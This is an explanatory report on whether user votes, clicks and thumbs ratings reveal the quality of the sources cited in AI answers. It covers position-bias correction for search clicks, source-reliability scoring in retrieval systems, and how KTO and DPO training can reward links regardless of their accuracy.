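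The team then altered the reference lists without changing the answers. Giving references the wrong year or scrambling the words in their titles lowered the judges' likelihood of choosing an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past had a larger effect than years in the future, even though a paper can't come from the future. Swapping the web addresses among the references, so that links led to the wrong papers, lowered the likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. The judges therefore responded to some visible errors in the references but largely missed the wrong links.

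### Which claims people want a source for

A rating of a whole answer can't show which of its claims needed a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people directly, showing them pairs of sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked with problems such as vagueness, bias or jargon. For each of 2,596 pairs, one of 402 participants chose the sentence that needed a citation more.

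People wanted sources for medical sentences more than for sentences in any of the seven other categories. They chose medical sentences over vague ones 76% of the time, and over sentences full of jargon, the closest category, 57% of the time. By this measure, people would want a source for the claim that ashwagandha can damage the liver more than for a vague sentence about its history.

Ando and Harada also gave the pairs to 11 language models. The stronger models showed a similar preference for medical citations, but none matched people's choices on more than 63% of the pairs. Most were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had labeled "citation needed", probably because the label appeared so often in their training data. They chose sentences with numbers up to 23% less often than people did, and sentences with people's names up to 20% less often.

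The results concern where people want a citation. Participants did not see or judge any sources. A person may want a link beside a health claim and be satisfied with any link.

### Do people open the links?

In ordinary use, people seldom open the sources an AI answer cites. Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to share them, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in about 1% of searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, so the summary may not account for all of that difference.

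People who have been asked to judge an answer check its sources more often, but still rarely. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students clicked ChatGPT's citations most often, but still only about 12% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including for an assistant with less accurate references. The percentages are only a rough guide because the sample was small and came from one university.

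Citations can raise trust even when nobody opens them. In a randomized experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

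Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. We can't tell from the experiment whether they checked because they were already suspicious or lost trust after seeing the address.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults, read answers about topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding links increased trust on average, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The effect was significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for vaccines or healthcare, so it may not apply to a question about a supplement.

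In this experiment, people who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more but spent less time on them. Ding and colleagues found the opposite relationship between trust and checking. The two studies measured different behavior, but together they suggest that a click on a citation isn't a reliable sign of either trust or doubt.

Li and Aral also tested the effect of other people's ratings. Some answers showed the share of users who had supposedly found them helpful. The researchers had picked this number at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and 5% to 35% for others. People trusted the answers with low numbers less. A rating can therefore affect how later readers judge an answer even when the rating contains no information about quality.

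### What a vote says about a source

The general public's votes are very weak evidence of whether an answer's citations support its claims. On Search Arena, an answer that is otherwise evenly matched with its rival has a 57.1% chance of winning if it has one more unit of supporting citations, and a 56.8% chance if it has one more unit of irrelevant ones. A company that trained a model on such votes would reward it for adding citations, almost regardless of whether they supported its claims.

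Researchers' votes are more informative. On SciArena, the same calculation gives 53.9% for supporting citations and 46.2% for irrelevant or contradicting ones. A single vote is still a weak signal, but the votes favor supporting citations overall, and thousands of them together could be useful.

Models that cite sources more often aren't necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models questions about the news and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 gave citations in 98% of its responses and was accurate 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 85% of its responses and was accurate 94% of the time. The study found no significant correlation between how often a model cited sources and how accurate it was, although six models are too few to rule one out.

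It is unclear how well any of this applies to thumbs-up ratings in a product. Someone rating a single answer has no second answer to compare it with, so the number of links may matter less than in a side-by-side comparison, and a pleasant tone or a quick reply may matter more.

Even the researchers' votes don't measure how well a model chooses between kinds of source. That choice matters because a cited page can fully support a claim and still be wrong. SciArena's models could cite only the scientific papers they were given, so the votes can show whether a model used those papers well, but not whether it would have been right to rely on a paper over a forum thread.

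## What do clicks on search results measure?

A click singles out one page, so it seems to be better evidence about a source than a vote on a whole answer. Clicks are also plentiful, and Google trains both Navboost and RankEmbed on them. But people can only click on results they notice, and they mostly notice the ones near the top. This leads to position bias, the tendency to click a result because it is placed high, whatever its quality.

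Search engineers can correct for position bias with a fairly simple formula. It works well in simulations, but on real search logs it has done little to bring rankings closer to expert judgment. Clicks are even harder to interpret in AI search, where people read an answer before they decide whether to open a source.

### What people look at before they click

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The first round produced usable eye-tracking data from 29 students. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first much more. They gave far less attention to results from about the sixth down, which they usually had to scroll to see.

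The first result may simply have been better. To test this, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the order of Google's results for some of them. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

Clicks do depend on relevance. Students shown results in reverse order behaved as if they could tell that the top ones were poor. They looked at more results and clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, and the average rank of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03.

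Clicks also depend on trust in Google. Separate judges had ranked the same results by how promising they looked. In the swapped group, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the first in 15 of 16 cases when the judges preferred it, and still chose it in 10 of 17 cases when the judges preferred the second.

Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results, so a mediocre page can get a click because the pages around it are worse. Among clicks on the top five positions, students with reversed results chose pages that the judges had ranked 3.27th on average, compared with 2.67th for the other groups.

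The second round had usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students, five of them in the reversed group, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is better evidence that someone prefers one result to another than that the result is good. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably preferred the third to the two above it. In the first round, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 81% of the time, not far below the 90% rate at which judges agreed with each other. But these comparisons can only favor a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) that a ranker trained on them therefore tends to reverse the list. They proposed keeping every click but changing how much each one counts.

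### How the correction works

Their method uses the examination model, which splits the chance of a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(judged relevant)

The click rate for a search result is the chance that a person looks at a result in that position, multiplied by the chance that someone who has looked wants to open it. Dividing the click rate by the chance of looking therefore gives the chance of wanting to open the result.

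Suppose a search engine shows two pages 1,000 times each, page A always at rank 1 and page B always at rank 5.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 5 |
| Clicks in 1,000 showings | 200 | 100 |
| Raw click rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance that people examine this rank | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Corrected rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Page A gets twice as many clicks, but people who actually look at page B are twice as likely to open it.

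To train a ranker, engineers apply the same idea to each click. They weight it by 1 divided by the chance of examination, which statisticians call the propensity, so the method is known as inverse-propensity weighting. A click at rank 1 counts as 1.25 clicks and a click at rank 5 counts as 5. Training then looks for the ranker with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ (rank that the new ranker gives the clicked page) / (chance of examination at the page's old rank)

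With raw clicks, placing A first and B second gives a total of 200 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 400, which is lower than the 500 for the opposite order, so A stays on top. With weighted clicks, placing A first gives 250 × 1 + 500 × 2 = 1,250, while placing B first gives a lower total of 1,000, so B moves up.

The search engine needs an estimate of how often people examine each rank. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel get one by occasionally swapping the top result with a lower one. If the same page gets clicks in 24% of showings at rank 1 and 6% at rank 5, people must examine rank 5 a quarter as often, because the page's quality hasn't changed. Only these ratios matter for choosing between rankers.

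The team first tested the method on simulated clicks. With more data, the corrected ranker approached the performance of one trained on complete human ratings, while a ranker trained on raw clicks barely improved. The correction still helped when almost 60% of clicks were on irrelevant pages. But the simulated users followed the examination model, so these tests could not show whether real people follow it.

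Errors in the examination figures can also do harm, especially when the figures are too low. If the true figure for rank 5 is 40%, page B's true rate is 0.25, the same as page A's, and the correction has wrongly doubled it.

The team also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. They spent a week swapping results to estimate how often people looked at each position, then trained a ranker on 21 days of clicks. To compare it with the site's hand-built ranker, they mixed results from both into one list and counted which ranker's results people clicked. The new ranker did significantly better, which is evidence that users preferred its results, though experts might not have agreed.

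### What the correction cannot repair

In the eye-tracking study, students looked at the top two results about equally but still favored the first. The examination model misses this effect because it assumes that a high position only makes people more likely to look. Suppose 80 of page A's 200 clicks came from people who opened it just because Google put it first. Weighting would count those 80 clicks as 100, giving page A credit it didn't earn. In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020), Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke propose correcting for this trust in Google's ranking by subtracting an estimate of such clicks and then rescaling the rest.

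Another problem is that people decide whether to click after reading a title and a short extract, so a click reflects their judgment of the listing, not the page. An alarming headline about ashwagandha could get many clicks from people who are then disappointed by the page. In the second round of the eye-tracking study, preferences inferred from clicks matched judgments of the listings 83% of the time and judgments of the pages 78% of the time, a difference too small to be conclusive. Google also records quick returns to the results page, which could reveal some of these disappointments.

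Weighting can't help a page that nobody sees, because the page has no clicks. The method works only if every relevant page has some chance of being seen, and a page at rank 60 has almost none.

Clicks are also hard to interpret when a ranking never changes, even for pages that people see every day. If page A is always first, its 20% click rate fits an examination rate of 80% and a relevance of 0.25 as well as it fits 40% and 0.50. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) discusses this problem in models that learn both quantities from the same clicks. A live search engine may never swap documents between positions, and so never collect the data needed to separate the two. Meanwhile, the top page keeps getting clicks that seem to justify its position.

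Even if the clicks are honest and the correction is perfect, the corrected rates measure what searchers want to open. Suppose page A is a health agency's warning about ashwagandha and page B is a forum thread full of satisfied users. The thread has the higher corrected rate, and people who notice both pages may in fact prefer to read it, but that isn't evidence that daily use is safe. In this case the correction would move the less reliable source up.

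### The tests on Baidu's clicks

For years, academics mostly tested these corrections on simulated clicks, because search companies rarely release real ones. Then the Chinese search engine Baidu published a dataset of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, along with a separate test set of about 7,000 queries. Experts had graded nearly 400,000 results for those queries on relevance, from 0 to 4. In the first experiments on the dataset, none of four standard corrections clearly beat training on raw clicks.

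Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that flaws in those experiments might be to blame. One correction had used examination figures that didn't come from Baidu's data, and a random ordering of the test results scored higher than any trained ranker. The team cleaned the data, estimated position bias from Baidu's own clicks and tuned each method carefully.

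The corrections still brought little or no gain. In one typical comparison, the ranker trained on raw clicks scored 7.84 and the best position-corrected version scored 7.89, on a measure that is higher when highly graded results appear near the top. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s that uses no clicks, scored 9.54. Changing other parts of the training formula had a much larger effect than correcting for position. When the corrections were used to train language models from scratch, one correction improved the score and others made it much worse.

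The data did contain position bias. Four methods of estimating it gave similar answers, and correcting for it made the rankers better at predicting clicks, but not at predicting the experts' grades.

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Real users may behave in more complicated ways than the model allows for. The training data contain only results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the test set includes pages from much further down, so a ranker trained on clicks had few bad results to learn from. Experts may also disagree with users, whose needs they can only guess from a few words. The mismatch between training and test data is a good reason not to generalize the result to all clicks.

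Several later studies found much the same thing. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Raw clicks | Clicks corrected for position | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | 7.84 | 7.89 | 9.54 (keyword matching) |
| de Haan and Hager, 2024 | 0.366 | 0.375 | 0.539 (trained on expert grades) |
| Yu and colleagues, February 2025 | 0.495 | 0.493 to 0.495 | 0.502 (also corrected for satisfied users) |
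| Yu and colleagues, November 2025 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.882 (trained on a language model's grades) |

De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, found a small but significant gain from correcting clicks for position. A ranker trained on a much smaller set of expert grades did far better, though the test favored it by using the same kind of grades. Its lead was largest on queries that Baidu's own ranking seemed to handle badly. De Haan and Hager suggest that users may not have been able to click the best pages for those queries because Baidu never showed them.

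Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, offer a partial fix. Among Baidu sessions with any clicks, about two-thirds had one click and almost all the rest had two. People seem to stop once they have what they need, so an unclicked result may be perfectly good. The team added a third factor to the model:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant) × P(the query gets any click at all)

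This worked best of the methods they compared, but it only raised the score from 0.495 to 0.502. In their experiment, every ranker trained on clicks except one beat BM25, the reverse of what Hager and colleagues found. The two teams gave their rankers different information about each page, which may explain why clicks did worse than keyword matching in one experiment and not the other.

Yu and colleagues also found that some clicks are more informative than others. A ranker trained on sessions whose only click was at rank 4 did better than one trained on clicks at rank 2 or 3, even though it had less training data. Phones usually show three results at once, so people who scroll to the fourth may have rejected the first three.

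Clicks contain information that text alone lacks. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on a language model's relevance grades, using a Baidu dataset and logs from Sogou, another Chinese search engine. On Baidu, the rankers trained on clicks did slightly better on common queries (0.627 to 0.620), while those trained on the language model's grades did better on rare ones (0.621 to 0.571).

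Their explanation is that a common query brings up many pages on the right topic, and clicks help separate the good ones from the poor ones. Rare queries get too few clicks for this, and matching the query's meaning matters more. The evidence that clicks capture a page's quality is indirect, since it comes from seeing which extra information improved each ranker. But it is a reason to expect clicks to help more with "ashwagandha side effects" than with a question about ashwagandha and an uncommon drug.

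### What changes when an AI answer comes first

This research applies most directly to assistants, such as Gemini, that find pages through a ranker trained on ordinary search clicks. Any position bias that remains in the ranker could affect which pages the assistant reads. The examination model fits clicks on an assistant's own citations less well.

People clicked a source in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary in the Pew study. This figure is slightly low because it covers at most the first three sources in each summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own account of the study, reports that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. When the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and for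 differences between people, those who saw a summary were still less likely to click a search result and more likely to stop browsing. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the summaries caused this.

At that rate, a summary shown 1,000 times would get about ten clicks, divided among its sources. Chance alone would often move that count up or down by three, so ten clicks would give a much less steady estimate than Page A's 200 did.

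Click rates vary widely with the setting and how researchers count clicks. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* describes a small user study in which 19% of people on phones and 7.4% on desktop computers clicked a citation. Rates may also have changed since Pew collected its data in March 2025. The marketing agency Seer Interactive measured a click rate of 1.3% for searches with AI Overviews in December 2025 and 2.4% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*.

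A newspaper's readers clicked much more. For *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 people who searched its website in late 2024 to see either ordinary results or the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The AI answer raised the share of searches that led to a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points and lowered the share that led to a click on an ordinary result by 21 points. People who search a newspaper's site are probably more interested in reading articles than people who ask Google a quick question.

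An AI answer also changes what a click means. Lee and colleagues note that readers may click for more detail, to verify a claim or to fill a gap in the answer. A health agency's page could therefore get fewer clicks than a forum thread because it contributed more to the answer. If the answer explains the agency's liver warning fully, few people need to open the page, but a vague mention of "other users' experiences" might send more of them to the thread.

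Yu and colleagues' third factor addresses a similar problem by accounting for people who stop because they are satisfied, but it applies equally to every result on a page. An AI answer can remove the need to open one of its sources and increase the need to open another, so a correction would have to estimate this effect separately for each citation.

Doubt can also lead people to check a source, as it may have in Ding and colleagues' experiment. In the user study reported by Search Engine Land, a third of the people who left an AI Overview went to Reddit, YouTube or forums, apparently to check its answer. A system that counted those visits as approval would favor those sites partly because people distrusted its answers.

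The absence of a click is also ambiguous. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how trained judges reviewed recordings of search sessions for Microsoft and decided whether each query had succeeded. They judged that 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click had succeeded and 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click had failed. Microsoft deliberately included more of the sessions that are hard to interpret, so these rates aren't typical.

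Microsoft then trained a model to predict success from scrolling, time on the page and whether people reworded their query. For queries without a click, it scored 68% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The model proved useful in one experiment, where a new ranking increased clicks but reduced the number of successful searches without a click. The team investigated further instead of launching it. The judges worked from recordings and didn't ask users whether they were satisfied, so a search could easily count as a success when the user believed a wrong answer and left.

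Placement affects clicks on citations too. Google's desktop page highlights up to three sources beside an AI Overview, and its mobile page may show none until the user asks for more. In the small user study, people typically scrolled through only the first 30% of the overview, so they probably didn't see many of the lower links. Being cited at all is also a kind of placement. In Seer Interactive's data, pages cited in an AI Overview had a click rate of about 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for uncited pages on the same kind of results page. The citation may have attracted the extra clicks, or Google may tend to cite pages that people would have clicked anyway.

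The swap experiment that separates these effects in ordinary search is harder to run on an AI answer. A search engine can swap its first and fifth results without making either one false, but if an assistant swapped the links after two sentences, each sentence would cite the wrong page. An assistant could safely reorder a separate list of sources, but this wouldn't measure how often people notice links within the text. Lee and colleagues suggest experiments that keep the question and source articles the same while independently varying the answer and where its citations appear. Their own experiment introduced the answer and its links together, so it can't separate the effect of one from the other.

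## How does a rating of an answer become credit for its sources?

A rating covers a whole answer, so a system that learns about sources from ratings has to divide the credit or blame among the sources used in that answer. Some experimental systems explicitly keep a score for each source and change it after every rating. Training the language model on ratings can also credit sources unintentionally, if well-rated answers tend to cite the same websites.

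Both methods have worked in experiments with accurate feedback. But ordinary users miss many errors, so a poor source can earn almost the same ratings as a good one. Even accurate feedback can train a model to choose sources by name instead of checking what they offer.

### Keeping a score for each source

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, built an assistant that retrieves documents from independent owners. A public blockchain stores the sources' scores, so that no single company can quietly change them. Each source *i* starts with a reliability score *R*ᵢ of 10. After each answer, a user or an automatic check marks it correct or incorrect, and the system updates the score of every source whose documents the model read:

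*R*ᵢ ← *R*ᵢ + *f*(*d*) if the answer is correct

*R*ᵢ ← *R*ᵢ − *f*(*d*) if the answer is incorrect

Here *f*(*d*) is how much document *d* contributed to the answer. When no correct answer is available, the system estimates *f*(*d*) by leaving out some of the document's sentences and regenerating the answer. A sentence scores high if the answer changes a lot without it, and *f*(*d*) is the average score of the document's sentences. The method approximates the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint reward according to what each participant adds.

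Suppose an answer about ashwagandha draws mostly on a forum thread, with an *f* of 0.3, and a little on a health agency's page, with an *f* of 0.1. A thumbs-up raises the forum's score by 0.3 and the agency's by 0.1, and a thumbs-down lowers them by the same amounts. *f* reflects how much a document shaped the answer, whether or not the document was right. If the thread is wrong and the user gives a thumbs-up without noticing, the forum still gains three times as much as the agency.

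The system scores a source's usefulness separately from its reliability. If nothing in the documents supports the answer, the system lowers only their sources' usefulness, so a good source doesn't lose reliability because the model ignored it and made something up.

For later questions, the system combines reliability with an ordinary relevance score:

final score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

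The setting α determines how much a source's record counts, after the system has rescaled reliability to run from 0 to 1.

Lu and colleagues tested this on six simulated sources that supplied Wikipedia documents. They replaced the words that gave the right answers with random words, at rates from 0% in the cleanest source to 100% in the worst. The cleanest source's share of use rose from about 40% in the first 100 questions to over 80% later. With the smaller of two language models, accuracy was 43%, compared with 31% for a system without source scores and 44% for one with only clean documents.

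The gain nearly disappeared when each source held only some of the documents, because the most reliable source often had nothing relevant to the question. Accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%. Setting α to 1, which ranks documents purely by their source's record, did much worse than giving reliability and relevance equal weight. The questions came from a dataset with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with ratings from people who are unsure of the answer.

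Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep a weight for each type of source instead of each individual source. They chose the starting weights by hand, including 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages and 0.40 for user-generated content. Their system multiplies a document's relevance by the weight for its type. After each question it can adjust the weights:

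new weight = old weight + 0.05 × feedback, with limits of 0.10 and 1.00

The researchers simulated perfect feedback. It was +0.3 if a document's source type was one they expected to be relevant, −0.5 if the document was one of the false ones they planted, and −0.1 otherwise. They ran the update over just 10 health questions, using a collection of 120 documents. The weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995, and the weight for peer-reviewed research reached the limit of 1.00. The weights for blogs, user-generated content, AI-generated content and unknown sources didn't change because none reached the top five results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon describe the test as a demonstration under ideal conditions, not as evidence that the method would work with real users.

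The upper limit stops any source type from gaining an unlimited advantage, but it can also erase useful differences. The gap between peer-reviewed research and government pages shrank from 0.05 to 0.005 only because one of them reached the limit. Weights for whole types need fewer ratings than weights for individual websites, but they give a careful forum post the same weight as a careless one. A type that starts with a low weight may never receive the ratings that would raise it.

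### Storing feedback about particular facts

A website can be right about liver injury and out of date about doses, so even a score for each site is crude. Two other systems store feedback about individual claims and reuse it when they answer later questions.

*Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2026) describes FLARE, an Intel system that collects written corrections. A language model turns each comment into a factual statement, a style guideline, or both, and FLARE stores the result with a cleaned-up version of the original question. When a new question resembles a stored one, FLARE adds the correction to the text that the answering model reads.

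In one test, the basic system named Mikey Madison as the first American of Dominican descent to win an acting Oscar. With a stored correction, it gave the right answer, Zoe Saldaña. On 30 trivia questions about recent events, FLARE raised the average score from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5, as judged by a language model. The researchers built the test questions from examples that the feedback covered, so the gain shows that FLARE can reuse corrections for similar questions, not that it gets better at choosing sources.

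FLARE avoids much of the credit problem because users write corrections that explain what was wrong. But it doesn't lower the rank of the page that caused the error. It also turns the user into a source, because the correction enters the model's context alongside the retrieved documents. A mistaken or malicious correction could therefore affect other people's answers.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRAG*, pass ratings back to individual facts. Their system stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "Bob works at Zelo". To answer the question "Where does Eva's brother work?", it might follow a path from Eva to her brother Bob and from Bob to Zelo. EvoRAG then uses a rating of the answer in three steps:

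1. The answer gets a score from 1 to 5.
2. A language model reads the question, the answer, the score and the paths, and gives each path a value from −1 to 1 according to how much it helped or misled.
3. The system raises the scores of facts on paths that did better than average for that answer, and lowers the scores of facts on the other paths.

The next time a question involves Bob, EvoRAG ranks each fact by both its relevance and its accumulated score. If Zelo has gone out of business, repeated bad ratings should gradually lower the outdated fact's rank.

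EvoRAG was more accurate than three similar systems by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues also added its feedback method to two systems that retrieve passages of text, but the gains were smaller, at 2.8 and 1.9 points. A passage contains several facts, so a rating is weaker evidence about each one. Most web assistants retrieve passages or whole pages, so they might gain even less from this method.

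The feedback was also unusually good. Most of it came from a language model that had the correct answers, and its ratings were right about 93% of the time. Average ratings from ten PhD students worked about as well. When Fu and colleagues reversed 20% of the ratings, accuracy fell by only 2.4%, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many questions. Errors that users fail to notice don't cancel out in this way.

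### Why ordinary ratings reveal so little about accuracy

Suppose an assistant uses two sources, one that is wrong in 5% of answers and another that is wrong in 30%. Users notice only one error in ten, and always press thumbs-down when they do. They approve of 80% of all other answers, because people also press thumbs-down when an answer is slow, badly written or unwelcome. These numbers are invented, but they aren't especially pessimistic, given how rarely people checked links in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

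The approval rates are:

accurate source: 0.80 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.10) = 79.6%

error-prone source: 0.80 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.10) = 77.6%

One source makes six times as many errors as the other, but their approval rates differ by only two percentage points. The number of ratings needed to detect such a gap comes from a standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

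Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there isn't one and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The formula gives about 6,600 ratings per source. If users noticed every error, 84 per source would be enough.

| Share of errors users notice | Approval of accurate source | Approval of error-prone source | Ratings needed per source |
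|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.0% | 56.0% | about 84 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 68.0% | about 305 |
| 10% | 79.6% | 77.6% | about 6,600 |

A popular assistant could quickly collect 6,600 ratings of answers that cite Wikipedia. It might never collect that many for a specialist site on drug interactions, and it would need new ratings whenever the site's quality changed.

This also explains why EvoRAG's tolerance of reversed ratings is only mildly reassuring. Randomly reversing 20% of thumbs ratings would leave 60% of the original gap between two sources, but only 10% would remain if users missed nine errors in ten.

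The example makes the favorable assumption that people like both sources' answers equally apart from the errors. Suppose the error-prone source is a forum whose vivid stories make its answers more enjoyable, so that people approve of 83% of them when they notice no error. Its approval rate becomes 0.83 × 0.97, or 80.5%, above the accurate source's 79.6%. Collecting more ratings would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

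Credit is also harder to assign when an answer combines sources. If an assistant always retrieves the same two pages together, both pages get identical ratings, so the ratings can't show which one was responsible for a good or bad answer. Methods such as Shapley values can estimate which page the answer drew on more, but they can't determine which page was right.

Adding up points, as Lu and colleagues' system does, also favors sources that the system uses often. At 79.6% approval, 1,000 answers from the accurate source produce 796 gains and 204 losses, a total of +592 if each counts as one point. The error-prone source gets only +552 per 1,000 answers, but with 1,100 answers it gets +607 and ranks higher. Dividing each total by the number of ratings would remove this advantage.

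### Training a model on single thumbs

Companies can also use ratings to train the language model itself. One method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from individual answers that people liked or disliked. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the method for this kind of feedback because it is cheaper and easier to collect than comparisons between answers.

KTO starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

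*r* = log [ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy of the model from before training. If *r* is positive, the model has become more likely to write that answer. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, depends on the rating. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, it is:

thumbs-up: λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))]

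thumbs-down: λ₋ × σ(β(*r* − *z*))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference point *z* estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the original copy. β controls how sharply the loss responds to changes in *r*, and the two λ values set how much likes and dislikes count.

For example, let β be 0.1, *z* be 0 and both λ values be 1. Before training, *r* is 0 and the loss is 0.5 for either rating. If *r* rises to 10, the loss falls to 0.27 for an answer with a thumbs-up but rises to 0.73 for one with a thumbs-down. Training therefore makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. If the model makes a liked answer more likely by changing its behavior indiscriminately, *z* also rises and cancels the benefit, which pushes the model to learn what distinguishes the liked answers.

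This formula has no term for sources. An assistant's search results usually form part of *x*, and its links form part of *y*. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces of text, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and KTO applies the same multiplier to every piece. A thumbs-up on the ashwagandha answer therefore encourages its friendly tone, its claim about safety and its link to the forum. Over thousands of ratings, the effects on features unrelated to approval should roughly cancel out, but the effect on links to a particular site won't if the site tends to appear in answers that people like, whatever their reason for liking them. If training also covers the model's search queries, ratings could also change which pages it finds.

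KTO works well with uneven feedback, which matters if users give far more likes than dislikes, or the reverse. If there are ten dislikes for every like, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each like 10 to 15 times the weight of a dislike. In one experiment they discarded up to 90% of the liked answers, and KTO still did better than a leading method that learned from full pairs.

It also gives little weight to examples where *r* is already very far from *z*. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful protection against mistaken ratings, but warn that the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are necessary for training. If training has already made a claim much more likely, an expert's complaint about it might therefore have little effect.

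Researchers still build on KTO, as in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026). OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead for the GPT-4o update, but a thumbs rating also applied to the whole answer.

### Training a model on pairs

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, learns from two answers to the same prompt when someone has chosen the better one. With *r* defined as before, the loss is:

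loss = −log σ(β(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, where the gap in strength is β times the difference in *r*. Training lowers the loss by making the winner more likely relative to the loser.

Comparing answers to the same question removes some of the noise in single ratings, such as differences in how hard the questions are. It also changes how sources get credit. If both answers cite the health agency, the model learns little about the agency from the comparison. If the winner cites the agency and the loser cites the forum, the difference in links gets part of the credit, even if the voter chose the winner only for its length.

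One such pair has little effect, but if one source appears in the winning answer most of the time, the model can learn to prefer that source instead of learning what made those answers better.

### When a source's name becomes a shortcut

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Source Preference in the Wild*, after checking whether existing models favor some sources. They gave 12 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or scientific papers. The models searched the web, received the title, address and a short extract for up to 10 results at a time, and chose which ones to show the user.

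A model might choose one source more often just because its items are better, so Song and colleagues compared items that met the same requirements. For example, two shirts might both be blue, machine-washable and under $50. Another language model checked that the items met the requirements, without seeing the website names. The researchers also rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position. They used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to give each source a preference score. A score of +10 means that a model chose the source's items 10 percentage points more often than comparable items from an average source.

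All 12 models favored some sources and avoided others in all three domains, and these sources were mostly the same from model to model. The table shows the range of scores across the models.

| Domain | Source | Preference score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Walmart | +11 to +25 |
| Shopping | Amazon | −6 to +27 |
| Shopping | Reddit | −37 to −13 |
| Accommodation | Booking.com | +6 to +21 |
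| Accommodation | Expedia | −21 to −3 |
| Accommodation | Reddit | −51 to −24 |
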